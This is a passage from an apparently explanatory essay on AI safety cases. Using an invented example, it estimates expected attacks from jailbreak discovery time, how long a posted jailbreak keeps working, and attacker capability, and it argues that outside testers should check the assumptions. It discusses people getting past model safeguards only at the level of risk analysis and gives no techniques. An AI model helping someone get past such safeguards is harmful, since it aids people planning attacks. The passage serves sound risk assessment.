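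The inputs to a safety case are also mostly guesses. Nobody has a reliable count of people who would use a chatbot to plan a mass attack, and the estimates of how long a jailbreak takes come from testers who are skilled, paid and law-abiding. In the invented example, the ten most persistent people might also be the most capable. If the model's help raised their chance of success by five percentage points instead of 0.1, a jailbreak that took 10 minutes would lead to about 1.5 extra attacks a year, and one that took 30 hours would lead to 0.5. The longer time would then cut the risk by two thirds instead of 99%.

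A safety case can also become outdated suddenly. A company that had based its estimate on thousands of hours of human red-teaming would have had to replace it in February 2026. Companies could include in their estimates the chance that somebody discovers a method that takes much less effort, but they have few past cases to base that chance on. The company that profits from the release usually also designs the test and sets the acceptable risk, so outside testers should at least check the measured effort and the assumptions about attackers.

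Even with rough inputs, the calculation can show which assumptions a decision depends on. In the invented example, reducing the time a posted jailbreak keeps working from 36.5 days to four cuts the expected number of attacks by about four fifths. Raising the time needed to find a jailbreak from 30 hours to 100 has no effect, because the ten people who would spend 30 hours would also spend 100.
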